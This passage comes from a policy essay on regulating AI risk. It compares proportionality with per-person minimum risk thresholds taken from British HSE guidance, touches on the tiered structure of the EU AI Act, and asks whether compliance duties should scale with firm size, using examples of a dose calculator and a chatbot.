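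AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* responds to the same uncertainty in nearly the opposite way. It favours rules for specific uses, and redress after harm occurs. Redress would suit the shopping assistant, whose owner can refund $2 to each user. But redress can compensate only a dead patient's family, not the patient, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay compensation or receive it.

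### A minimum for every person

Critics also object that proportionality adds up harms as if it didn't matter who suffers them. They think everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection, whether in a group of 200 or 10 million.

British safety regulation puts numbers on this idea. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggests limits on a person's yearly risk of death. For members of the public on whom others impose a risk, anything above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the organisation has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

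The risk from the dose calculator is a hundred times the public limit, so it would need attention before anyone added up the losses. The same rule can reveal a problem in a widely used product. If the public chatbot's errors are concentrated in questions about methotrexate, a patient who asks weekly may have a 40 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer within a year. If one in 100 such answers led to a death, that patient's yearly risk would be about 1 in 250, even though the risk to the average user was tiny. HSE therefore tells its inspectors to judge risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard.

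A minimum has weaknesses too. HSE notes that it can push people to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and so to spend too much for small benefits. A minimum also gives no reason to examine the shopping assistant, because nobody loses more than $2, even though the losses total $20 million a year. HSE therefore applies the minimum first and weighs costs against benefits once it is met. Many people seem to reason similarly. Sunstein cites experiments in which participants were asked how to distribute goods and services, and most chose to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum.

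Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes a comparable structure in the AI Act, which bans intolerable uses, imposes heavy duties on high-risk ones and places few or none on the rest. But the Act sets no numerical limit for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. A regulator can say that a 1-in-100 risk of death is too high, but has no similar figure for the risk of wrongly rejecting a job application.

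### Duties that favour large firms

Heavy duties can also protect the companies best able to bear them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that large firms can afford compliance teams, while smaller ones have to pay consultants or build the expertise from scratch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reviews the GDPR and finds that its costs fell on small firms while large ones benefited, though the size of those costs is less certain. It concludes that the heaviest duties should apply only to the largest processors of data.

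Basing scrutiny on a firm's size would work well for the shopping assistant, whose owner is large and affects millions of people. For the dose calculator, it would reduce scrutiny where patients are most likely to die. A wrong dose harms a patient just as much when the firm is small, even if an assessment is a greater burden for that firm.

Sources differ on whether a firm's size should count. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of an evaluation against the developer's capacity. HSE says its inspectors can't consider a firm's size or finances when they decide whether it has reduced a risk far enough. The proposal concerns the cost of producing evidence, while HSE's rule mainly concerns the cost of safety itself. Even so, a small firm that can't afford to test whether its product could kill people can't know whether it needs to make the product safer.

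A regulator could avoid the conflict by keeping the standard the same and making it cheaper for small firms to meet. It might publish a free set of test cases for dose calculators, or pay for an outside pharmacist and recover the money through a levy on the industry's revenue. The six-person firm would then have to answer the same questions as a large one, and withdraw the calculator if the answers were bad.
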